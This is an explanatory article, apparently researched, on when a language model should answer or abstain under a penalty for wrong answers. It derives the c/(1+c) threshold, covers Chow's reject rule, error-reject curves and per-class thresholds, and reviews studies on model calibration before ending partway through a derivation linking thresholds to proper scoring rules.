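# When an AI should answer and when it should abstain: the reject-option rule and its limits

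## The choice between answering and abstaining

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can either answer a factual question or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Older work on pattern recognition calls this rejecting, so the rule for when a system should abstain is known as the reject-option rule. The choice matters because a language model's wrong answers look much like its right ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a small test from November 2025 in which they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for. Each system gave a different wrong expansion instead of abstaining or asking for more context.

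Suppose someone asks a model who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, a sample question from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The model can produce a name, and it assigns a 60% probability to that name being correct. Should it give the name or abstain?

Whether a model that is 60% sure should answer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Answering is then worth 0.6 − 0.4c points on average. With a penalty of 1, this is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer. With a penalty of 3, it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain, although its knowledge has not changed. The two options break even at a penalty of 1.5, or at 9 for a model that is 90% sure. In general, a model should answer when its probability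 of being right exceeds the threshold c/(1+c).

The penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer is used. A reader who wants a name to look up loses little if the name is wrong, while a committee that engraves it on a plaque loses more. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by contrasting a made-up acronym, which does little harm, with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. That ranking is consistent with a penalty of 0.1 or 100, but the model that is 60% sure should answer under the first penalty and abstain under the second.

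### Outcomes, confidence and coverage

A reply to a factual question is either right, wrong or an abstention. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, labels these outcomes "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Much of the later work relies on this test.

People and models hedge, so it can be hard to tell an answer from an abstention. The grading instructions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, classify a reply by whether it commits to an answer. A reply that names one person counts as an answer, right or wrong, even if it adds that the speaker is unsure and would have to check, while a reply that lists several candidates and settles on none counts as not attempted. The number of abstentions therefore depends partly on how a grader reads the replies.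 In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found that 12.7% of replies from 12 versions of small open models declared an abstention in the first sentence. The grader counted a further 7.7% as abstentions even though they contained no such declaration. A simple program that looks for phrases like "I don't know" would have missed this second group.

Confidence is the system's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Researchers can measure it by asking the model to state a number or by looking at the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. They can also show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability the model assigns to the reply "True". These methods can give different results, so a claim about a model's confidence is a claim about one way of measuring it.

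A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Kalai and colleagues take the standard comparison, with a weather forecaster, from the statistician Philip Dawid. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days, and the same holds for every other probability the forecaster uses.

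Two more measures describe what a system does with a whole set of questions. Coverage is the share of questions that it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of tests for made-up content, lists selective accuracy as "correct given attempted". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports its complement, the share of answers that are wrong, as selective risk.

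Ten invented questions show how these quantities fit together. On five of them a model has 80% confidence, and its best answer is right on four. On the other five it has 60% confidence, and its best answer is right on three. The model is perfectly calibrated on this set. It can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 3 | Score at c = 9 |
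|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | 7 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 70% | 4 | −2 | −20 |
| Answer only the five at 80% | 4 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 80% | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Abstain on all ten | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model scores highest by answering every question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, by answering only the questions it is more confident about when the penalty is 3, and by abstaining on every question when the penalty is 9. The average score per question is coverage × (a − (1 − a)c), where a is the selective accuracy and c is the penalty. For the middle row at c = 3, this gives 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1, or 1 point over ten questions.

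The bottom row shows why the error rate alone cannot be the goal. A system that always abstains never makes an error, but, as Terven and colleagues point out, it also provides no answers. Selective accuracy alone is little better as a target, because a system can raise it by answering only the one question it is surest of. By contrast, a developer who looks only at the number of right answers will always prefer the top row, however harmful the three errors are.

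Abstaining on every question scores zero, which is a useful baseline and harder to beat than it looks. When Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of 2025 that errors carried a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, worse than if they had never answered.

An experiment by Kumaran and colleagues shows this trade in a real model. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 questions with four options each. Without a way to abstain, the model got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining and warned that some questions might have no correct option, though every question had one. This time the model answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Coverage fell to 43.4% and selective accuracy rose to 69.1%.

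Abstaining removed 33.7 right answers and 22.9 wrong ones per hundred questions. This improves the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the reward for a right one. At a penalty of 1, the run with abstention scores 16.6 points per hundred questions, against 27.4 for the run without it. At a penalty of 3, the run with abstention scores higher, but its score of −10.2 is still below the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question.

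### Policy, probability and action

A model may score badly under a penalty because its probabilities were off, or because its probabilities were sound but its decisions were not based on them. Neither fault counts against the rule. It therefore helps to separate three questions, which call for different kinds of evidence: what the best policy is for a given probability and penalty, whether the system has a usable probability, and whether it acts on that probability.

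Once the payoffs are fixed, the best threshold for answering can be proved with arithmetic, and no experiment on a language model can confirm or overturn it. The proof establishes only that threshold. Terven and colleagues state explicitly that the scoring rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success.

A proof also takes the penalty for an error as an input. The documents that come with benchmarks (the standard tests on which developers compare models) are evidence of the penalty that the people running a test have set. In *SimpleQA Verified*, for example, the research organisation Epoch AI describes its own runs of that test. In the prompt it sends with each question, Epoch AI calls the exercise a guessing game, states that "There's no penalty for being wrong", and asks for a single best guess. The best policy under those terms is to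 answer every question, so a model that does so shows no lack of judgement. Such a document is not evidence of how the model would behave if errors were heavily penalised.

Researchers test whether a system has a usable probability by collecting its confidence scores, grading its answers and comparing the two. A usable probability must be roughly calibrated, and it must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose that the model in the ten-question example reports 70% on every question and gets seven right. It is still perfectly calibrated, but its confidence no longer separates the better answers from the worse. At a penalty of 3, where answering raises the expected score only if confidence is above 75%, it would abstain on everything and score 0, while the original model could score 1. In a more extreme case from Kalai and colleagues, a model answers every question wrongly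 and attaches 0% confidence to each answer, so it has no calibration error.

Measurements of how closely models' confidence matches their accuracy differ widely. For GPT-4o on the four-option questions, Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the probabilities the model assigned to the options, using a separate set of 1,000 questions. The remaining average gap between confidence and accuracy was under 5 percentage points, and a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 90% of pairs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten models to state their confidence in words on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The average gap ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points. Nearly all of it was presumably overconfidence, since most of the models claimed to be more than 75% sure on average while getting few answers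 right. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different models, questions and ways of reading confidence. But nobody can assess the claim that "language models are calibrated" without knowing which model, questions and measure it refers to.

Testing whether a system acts on its confidence requires both its confidence and its decision on the same question. Wang and colleagues had both, so their results can roughly separate failures to act on confidence from errors in the confidence itself. At penalties of 10 and above, where a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure, all ten models scored far below zero on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold to their stated confidence instead. Every score rose, by between 0.31 and 0.69 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. This gain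 measures what the models lost by not acting on their stated confidence. But every score was still below zero, which is worse than always abstaining, and this remaining loss comes from errors in the stated confidence.

Models can fail to abstain even when they can do the arithmetic. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so a model could only lose by answering. On graduate-level science questions, where the models also had to work out an answer and judge it, they abstained only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers removed the science and left a bare gamble with the same payoffs, the models declined it 93% to 99% of the time.

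But there is good evidence that confidence does influence abstention. Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, while it processed a question, pushing that activity toward the pattern typical of high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push toward high confidence. GPT-4o's abstention also followed its confidence, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. That threshold would suit a penalty of roughly 3.3, but the prompt included no penalty, only the advice that it is "better to be safe than sorry".

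To act on a probability, a system must therefore base its decisions on its confidence and move its cut-off when the penalty changes, and an experiment has to test these separately. GPT-4o's decisions did depend on its confidence in that experiment, but the stakes never changed, so the experiment did not test whether the cut-off would move. Counting abstentions cannot replace that test. Moon found that small open models abstained far more often when a line in the prompt offered "I abstain" as a permitted reply, but their abstention rate hardly responded to the threshold stated in the same prompt.

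## The proof that answering pays only above a threshold

Let p be the probability that a system's best answer to a question is right. Answering earns 1 with probability p and loses the penalty c with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − (1 − p)c.

Abstaining is worth 0 whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is the better choice exactly when p − (1 − p)c is greater than 0. Multiplying out the bracket turns this condition into p + pc − c > 0, and moving c to the other side gives p(1 + c) > c. Because c is not negative, 1 + c is positive, and dividing both sides by it leaves the direction of the inequality unchanged:

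p > c/(1 + c).

The right-hand side is the threshold t. When p equals t, answering and abstaining are both worth 0.

A system usually has more than one candidate answer. The expected score from answering, p − (1 − p)c, rises with p, so the most probable candidate is the best one to give, and if it falls below the threshold, so do all the others. On a whole test, the expected total is the sum of the expected scores on the separate questions, even if the system's errors tend to cluster, so making the better choice on each question gives the highest expected total. Choosing randomly between answering and abstaining cannot improve on this, because the resulting expected score is a weighted average of the scores for the two options and so never exceeds the larger one.

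Solving t = c/(1 + c) for the penalty gives c = t/(1 − t), which is the odds of being right at the threshold: a threshold of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 and a penalty of 3. Substituting this into the payoff gives a short formula for what answering gains over abstaining:

(p − t)/(1 − t).

This formula shows how much a wrong decision loses, as well as whether to answer or abstain. At a penalty of 3, a system that abstains when p is 0.76 gives up 0.04 points on average, while one that abstains when p is 0.95 gives up 0.8. Wrong decisions close to the threshold lose little, so small errors in p or t do little harm.

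### Payoffs on other scales

Few real tests or applications use the scale 1, 0 and −c. Suppose that a right answer is worth R, an abstention A and a wrong answer W, with R above A and A above W. Answering is worth pR + (1 − p)W on average. This exceeds A when p(R − W) > A − W, so the threshold is

t = (A − W)/(R − W).

The numerator is how much better abstaining is than a wrong answer, and the denominator is how much better a right answer is than a wrong one. Setting R = 1, A = 0 and W = −c gives c/(1 + c) again. Adding the same number to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves t unchanged. Any payoffs with R > A > W can therefore be rescaled to 1, 0 and −c, where c = (A − W)/(R − A).

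If an exam gives 4 marks for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank, the penalty is 1/4 of the reward and the threshold is 0.2. A candidate who guesses blindly among five options breaks even on average, and one who can rule out a single option should guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list exams that penalise wrong answers or used to, including India's JEE, NEET and GATE and older versions of the American SAT and GRE. They treat a penalty for errors and partial credit for blanks as equivalent, which follows from the formula. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a blank 0.75, then t = 0.75, the same as for a penalty of 3.

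Binary grading is the limiting case in which an abstention and a wrong answer both earn 0, so A = W and t = 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never optimal, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Their proof assumes only that some reply would earn the point. At least one reply must then have a positive probability of being right, and therefore a positive expected score, while an abstention always scores 0.

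Abstaining often has a cost of its own, because someone must then find the answer in another way. In systems that classify images or signals, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out, people may have to classify the rejected cases by hand, and a high rejection rate usually takes too much of their time. If each abstention costs k, then A = −k and the threshold falls to

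t = (c − k)/(1 + c).

If the penalty c for a wrong answer is 3, a penalty k of 0.5 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.625, and a k of 1 lowers it to 0.5. Once k reaches c, abstaining is as bad as answering wrongly, so the system should always answer.

The cost of abstaining may also depend on how good the alternative is. Suppose that a system passes each question on which it abstains to a person who is right with probability q and whose time costs h. Abstaining is now worth q − (1 − q)c − h, and putting this in place of A gives

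t = q − h/(1 + c).

If the person is right 95% of the time, the deduction for their time is 0.4 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, the system should answer when p exceeds 0.85. If there is no deduction for the person's time, the threshold is q, the person's accuracy, whatever the penalty. A wrong answer does the same harm whoever gives it, so the system should then answer only when it is more likely than the person to be right. q has to be the person's accuracy on the questions that the system would pass on, since these may be hard for people too.

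### Chow's rule

Engineers met this problem when they built machines to read print. Worn printing and electrical noise corrupt the characters these machines have to recognise. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns weights in advance to the consequences of the machine's decisions, and the best machine is the one with the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered a different goal, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

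Chow returned to the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) and worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Agrawala reprinted both of Chow's papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), a collection for engineers. By then character recognition was one of the few commercial uses of pattern recognition, but Agrawala wrote in the preface that the early work on it had used ad hoc techniques instead of the theory.

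The later literature usually states Chow's rule in losses instead of payoffs. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer a loss of 1, and an abstention a loss of d, which is between 0 and 1. The expected loss of answering is the probability of error, 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p < d, or equivalently when p exceeds the threshold t = 1 − d. Subtracting a payoff from 1 and dividing the result by 1 + c converts it to a loss. The payoffs 1, 0 and −c become 0, 1/(1 + c) and 1, so d = 1/(1 + c).

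| Penalty c | Threshold t | Chow's d | Payoff of answering at p = 0.6 | Payoff of answering at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues suggests 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 as natural thresholds but prints a penalty of 2 beside 0.75, although its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds, so a model that used the printed threshold with the printed penalty would abstain on questions where the expected gain from answering is up to 0.25 points. The preprint also reverses the rule in one sentence, which describes the best policy as replying "I don't know" when the probability of being right is greater than the target. The formula and the suggested prompt are both correct.

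### How errors fall as abstentions rise

Raising the threshold makes a system abstain more and err less. The error-reject curve plots the error rate against the abstention rate for every possible threshold. The error rate here is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, including those on which the system abstains.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write both rates as integrals. Let w be the probability that the best answer to a question is right, and let f(w) describe how common each value of w is. The abstention rate r(t) adds up all questions below the threshold. The error rate e(t) takes the questions above it and counts each in proportion to its chance of being wrong:

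r(t) = ∫ f(w) dw, from the lowest value of w up to t

e(t) = ∫ (1 − w) f(w) dw, from t up to 1.

We can find the slope of the curve by raising the threshold t by a tiny amount Δ. The system then abstains on a further fraction f(t)Δ of the questions, each of which it had a probability of about t of getting right. A share 1 − t of them would have been errors, so the error rate falls by (1 − t)f(t)Δ. Dividing the change in errors by the change in abstentions cancels f(t)Δ and leaves a slope of −(1 − t). The slope is therefore minus the error probability of the marginal case, a question right at the threshold, and doesn't depend on how many questions lie near it.

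At t = 0.75, abstaining on a hundred more questions removes about 25 errors and 75 right answers. With a penalty of 3 per error, this leaves the score unchanged, because avoiding 25 errors saves 75 points and giving up 75 right answers loses 75. Further abstention is worthwhile at a lower threshold, where the marginal questions contain more errors, but not at a higher one, where they contain fewer. The best point on the curve is therefore where its slope equals −1/(1 + c), or −d on Chow's scale.

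Suppose a system's probability of being right is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Its abstention rate is 2t − 1 and its error rate is (1 − t)². At t = 0.75, it abstains on half the questions, gets a fraction 0.0625 wrong, and answers the remaining 0.4375 correctly. With a penalty of 3, its average payoff is 0.4375 − 3 × 0.0625 = 0.25, while answering everything earns 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.

| Threshold | Abstention rate | Error rate | Selective accuracy | Payoff at c = 1 | Payoff at c = 3 | Payoff at c = 9 |
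|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.16 | −0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 87.5% | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 95% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each payoff column peaks at the threshold for its penalty. The table also shows that the threshold differs from selective accuracy, though the two are commonly confused. At a threshold of 0.75, the least certain answer has a 75% chance of being right, but 87.5% of all the answers given here are right. Someone who wants 87.5% of the released answers to be right and sets the threshold at 0.875 will make this system abstain on three-quarters of the questions instead of half.

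Chow also showed in 1970 that the error rate follows directly from the abstention rates. Integrating the formula for e(t) by parts gives

e(t) = ∫ r(w) dw, from t up to 1, minus (1 − t)r(t).

In the evenly spread case at t = 0.75, the integral is 0.1875 and the second term is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which leaves 0.0625 as before. The formula doesn't require graded answers. If a system's probabilities are sound, its developer can compute its error rate from how often it would abstain at each threshold. If graded answers show a higher error rate than the computed one, the system is overconfident.

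The same reasoning limits how much a well-calibrated system should abstain. Every question on which it abstains has an error probability of at least 1 − t. Hellman and Raviv infer that the error rate without any abstention must be at least (1 − t) × r(t), where r(t) is the abstention rate. Since 1 − t = 1/(1 + c), the abstention rate cannot exceed (1 + c) times that error rate. With a penalty of 3, a system that would get 95% of the questions right if it answered them all should abstain on no more than 20%. If it abstains on 40%, either its confidence is too low or its threshold is too high for the penalty.

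### Fixing an error limit or a coverage target

Some organisations cannot put a number on c. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) note in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that this is especially hard when the losses from errors and abstentions are measured in different units. A clinic, for example, would have to weigh harm to patients against hours of staff time. It may find it easier to set a limit, such as allowing at most 5% of released answers to be wrong or requiring the system to answer at least 80% of questions.

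Franc and colleagues study both kinds of limit. In the bounded-improvement model, the designer sets the largest acceptable share of errors among the answers and maximises coverage. In the bounded-abstention model, the designer sets the smallest acceptable coverage and minimises the share of errors among the answers. They credit both models to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, but Chow's second goal of 1957 was already a version of the bounded-abstention model, because when coverage is fixed, minimising errors overall also minimises the share of errors among the answers.

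Franc and colleagues prove that these two problems and Chow's original one have solutions of the same form. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss. It gives that answer if the loss is below a cut-off, abstains if it is above, and may have to choose at random between the two if it is exactly at the cut-off. When all errors carry the same penalty, the cut-off on expected loss is equivalent to a threshold on p.

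An exchange argument shows that no more complicated policy can do better than a threshold. Suppose a policy abstains on some questions where p is 0.8 and answers equally many where p is 0.7. Answering the first group instead of the second would leave coverage unchanged and reduce errors. A policy that allows such a swap is not optimal, so the best policy must answer questions in descending order of p, and the limit determines only where it stops.

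The random choice matters when many questions share the same probability. Suppose that at most 25% of answers may be wrong in the earlier invented example, which has five questions at 80% and five at 60%. Answering only the 80% questions gives an error share of 20%, while answering all ten gives 30%. The best policy is to always answer the 80% questions and to answer each 60% question with probability one-third. The system then answers 6.67 questions on average and gets 1.67 of them wrong, which is exactly 25%. Under a stated penalty, the system never needs to randomise, because answering and abstaining are worth the same at the threshold.

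Setting a limit still implies a judgment about how bad an error is, since every threshold corresponds to some penalty. In the evenly spread case, a 5% limit on the share of answers that are wrong gives a threshold of 0.9, which is the best policy only for someone who counts an error as nine times as bad as a right answer is good. A coverage target of 50% gives a threshold of 0.75 and an implied penalty of 3. But if the questions become harder, so that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same target gives a threshold of 0.5 and an implied penalty of 1. A developer who holds coverage constant therefore accepts answers that are less likely to be right as the questions get harder, even if the harm from a wrong answer has not changed.

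### What the proof assumes

The derivation assumes that the system knows its probability of being right and the penalty for an error, that each reply is right, wrong or an abstention, and that the payoff from one question does not depend on the decisions made on others. These conditions hold in a quiz with announced scoring, but each can fail in other settings.

Because the true penalty varies from one use to another, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold in each question's instructions, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A system that answers whenever its confidence exceeds the stated threshold can then be best at every threshold. If no threshold is stated, a cautious system does better when the penalty turns out to be high, and a bold one does better when it turns out to be low. In the evenly spread case with a true penalty of 3, a system that uses a threshold of 0.6 or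 0.9 instead of 0.75 still scores 0.16, out of a possible 0.25. A system that assumes a penalty of 1, and so answers everything, scores zero.

A single penalty also treats all errors as equally bad. If some are worse than others, the most probable answer may not be the best one to give. Suppose an elevator's capacity is 1,000 kg with probability 0.55 and 800 kg with probability 0.45, and a correct answer earns 1 point. Stating 1,000 kg when the truth is 800 could be dangerous and carries a penalty of 9, while the opposite mistake wastes a few trips and carries a penalty of 0.2. The more probable answer is worth 0.55 − 0.45 × 9 = −3.5, and the less probable one is worth 0.45 − 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.34, so the system should say 800 kg. The general form of Chow's rule that Franc and colleagues use covers such cases because it compares expected losses rather than probabilities. The rule still requires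 a reply to have one definite loss, and a biography with thirty claims, some true and some false, has no single probability of being right.

Payoffs can't be summed question by question when decisions affect one another. A reader may stop trusting a system after its first error, so its later correct answers have no value. If a team can check only twenty abstentions a day, each abstention carries a larger penalty on a busy day than on a quiet one. In both cases, the best decision on one question depends on the others, so a threshold worked out for a single question will be wrong.

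Philosophers use the same inequality as a rule for believing something or suspending judgement. On the Lockean thesis, a person should believe a claim exactly when their confidence in it is high enough. Kenny Easwaran, in *Dr. Truthlove* (2016), and Kevin Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* (2019), derive such a threshold by giving true beliefs a positive value, false beliefs a negative one and suspended judgement a value of zero. If these values are 1, −c and 0, a person who maximises expected accuracy believes a claim when its probability exceeds c/(1 + c). The rule applies to each belief separately, which leads to a well-known puzzle about lotteries. Someone who knows that exactly one of a hundred tickets will win is 99% sure that any given ticket will lose. With a threshold of 0.9, where c is 9, they should believe this of every ticket, although they know that one of these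 beliefs is false. Ninety-nine true beliefs and one false one score 99 − 9 = 90, while suspending judgement on all hundred scores 0. The inequality does not settle whether a rational person may hold beliefs that cannot all be true.

### When the probability is wrong

The most demanding assumption is that the model knows its true probability of being right. At a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75, so a model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will answer. Its reported confidence implies an average gain of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points per answer, but its actual average is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Over a hundred such questions it scores −60, while abstaining throughout would score 0. The gap between confidence and accuracy in this example is 30 percentage points, and the average gaps that Wang and colleagues measured on Humanity's Last Exam were all larger.

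The same overconfidence would do no damage at a penalty of 1, because the threshold is then 0.5 and answering is right whether the probability is 0.9 or 0.6. A wrong probability changes the decision only if the threshold lies between it and the true probability. The loss is then the distance from the true probability to the threshold, multiplied by 1 + c. An underconfident model that reports 60% but is right 90% of the time abstains at a penalty of 3 and gives up 0.6 points per question. An abstention never forfeits more than the 1 point for a right answer, while an overconfident answer can lose up to c, so at a penalty of 9 overconfidence can do much more damage.

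An external threshold can make a badly calibrated model useful, provided that the model's confidence ranks better answers above worse ones. Suppose that a model's reported 90% always means 60%, its reported 95% always means 80%, and so on upwards. A developer with graded examples can discover this and release only answers with a reported confidence of about 95% or more. Franc and colleagues define a proper uncertainty score as any number that ranks cases in the same order as their expected loss. They prove that this score, with a suitable cut-off, is enough to construct the best policy. They also propose two methods for learning such a score from graded examples for any existing classifier.

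Adjusting a single threshold does not help when the same reported confidence corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of question. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on every question in a test, half of them about chemistry and half about sport. It is right on 90% of the chemistry questions and 60% of the sports questions. At a penalty of 3, a chemistry answer gains 0.6 on average and a sports answer loses 0.6. With one threshold, the model either answers everything or abstains on everything, and it averages 0 either way. With a threshold of 0.75 for chemistry and 0.85 for sport, it answers only the chemistry questions and averages 0.3 over the whole test.

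Fumera and colleagues found this defect in Chow's rule for systems that sort cases into a fixed set of classes. Chow's proof that the rule is optimal assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, but in practice designers have to estimate them. In Fumera and colleagues' example, two classes overlap, and in the region of overlap the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then accepts cases from the first class that it should reject, and rejects cases from the second that it should accept. No value of the threshold corrects both errors. Using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second gives exactly the decisions that Chow's rule would give with the true probabilities.

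Fumera and colleagues therefore proposed a separate threshold for each class, and reported a proof that for any rejection rate, some set of thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's rule. This follows almost immediately, because setting all the thresholds to the same value gives Chow's rule. The proof doesn't show how much accuracy separate thresholds add or whether a designer can find good ones. Their algorithm starts with thresholds so low that the system rejects nothing, then repeatedly raises whichever threshold adds the most accuracy per additional rejection until it reaches the rejection limit. It may miss the best combination.

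They tested the method on remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using fifteen optical and radar measurements to label each pixel as sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. They trained two classifiers, a small neural network and a method that compares each pixel with its nearest neighbours, on 5,124 pixels and tested them on another 5,820. For the nearest-neighbour method, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at every rejection rate they tried, up to 20%, and the results for the neural network were similar. But they chose the thresholds using the same 5,820 test pixels. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a particular set of pixels better than one can, so the experiment probably overstates the gain on new images.

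A language model that answers free-form questions has no fixed list of classes, so a developer would have to group the questions another way, such as by topic or answer type. Each group needs enough graded examples to set its threshold reliably, and finer groups have fewer examples each. Separate thresholds also don't change how answers within a group rank by confidence, so if the model is more confident about its wrong chemistry answers than its right ones, no chemistry threshold will accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

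## Proper scoring rules as averages over thresholds

A system can also give its best answer to every question, state its confidence, and let each reader decide whether to use the answer based on the penalty they face if it is wrong. Readers can rely on the stated confidence only if the system reports it honestly, so the scoring rule must give the system its best expected score when it does.

The most obvious scoring rule is not proper. It gives a system a score equal to its stated confidence q when the answer is right and 1 − q when it is wrong. A system that believes its answer has a 70% chance of being right expects a score of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This rises with q, so the system does best by claiming to be certain.

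A proper scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability so that the expected score is highest when the system states its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a lower expected score. Statisticians often write these rules as losses, in which case stating the true belief gives the lowest expected loss.

### The Brier score and its relatives

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which takes its name from Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the squared gap between the outcome and the stated confidence, (y − q)², and lower is better. If the system's true belief is p, its expected loss is

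p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Once the system has chosen its answer, it cannot change the last term, p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If p is 0.7, for example, the expected loss is 0.21 when the system reports 0.7, 0.25 when it reports 0.9, and 0.30 when it reports 1.

Terven and colleagues note that the Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a lower score does not by itself show better calibration. In the earlier ten-question example, the model that reports 80% on five questions and 60% on the other five has an average Brier score of 0.20. A model that reports 70% on all ten has 0.21. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the first scores 0.01 lower only because its confidence distinguishes the questions it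 is more likely to get right.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) lists two other proper rules. The logarithmic score, or log score, is a loss of −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and higher scores are better. To make the three rules comparable, the table shows each as a loss that is zero for a right answer given with full confidence, using natural logarithms.

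| Confidence stated in a wrong answer | Brier loss | Log loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 1 |

All three rules reward honesty, but they differ greatly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a wrong answer is about a fifth larger at 99% confidence than at 90%. Under the log score it is twice as large, and at 100% confidence it is infinite, so no number of correct answers can offset it.

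### What a single penalty reveals

The payoff from answering or abstaining also scores a system's confidence, but only coarsely. Suppose a system states its confidence, and its answer is released only if that confidence meets an external threshold of 0.75. Confidences of 0.76 and 0.99 both lead to the answer being released, so a right answer earns the same payoff at either confidence, and so does a wrong one. Confidences of 0.10 and 0.74 both lead to abstention and a payoff of 0.

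This payoff is a proper scoring rule because stating the true belief always leads to the better of the two actions. But it is not strictly proper, since a system that is 99% sure loses nothing by stating 76%, and one that is 10% sure loses nothing by stating 74%. A test with a single penalty can therefore show only whether a system's confidence is above or below one threshold.

Testing a question at more penalties narrows the range of possible confidence levels. If a system answers at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 but abstains at 0.9, its confidence is between 75% and 90%, assuming that confidence stays the same while the threshold changes. As Moon points out, a system with fixed beliefs cannot abstain at one threshold and then answer the same question at a higher one.

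### From thresholds to the Brier score

With enough thresholds, the decisions would determine the confidence exactly, and the average payoff would become a strictly proper score.

The derivation is easiest after a change of scale. Since c = t/(1 − t), multiplying the usual payoffs of 1, −c and 0 by 1 − t gives 1 − t, −t and 0, the scale Terven and colleagues use. The payoff is then y − t for answering, where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and 0 for abstaining.

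Let a stated confidence q mean "answer at every threshold below q and abstain at every threshold above it". If all thresholds between 0 and 1 count equally, the average payoff is

∫ (y − t) dt, from 0 to q, = yq − q²/2.

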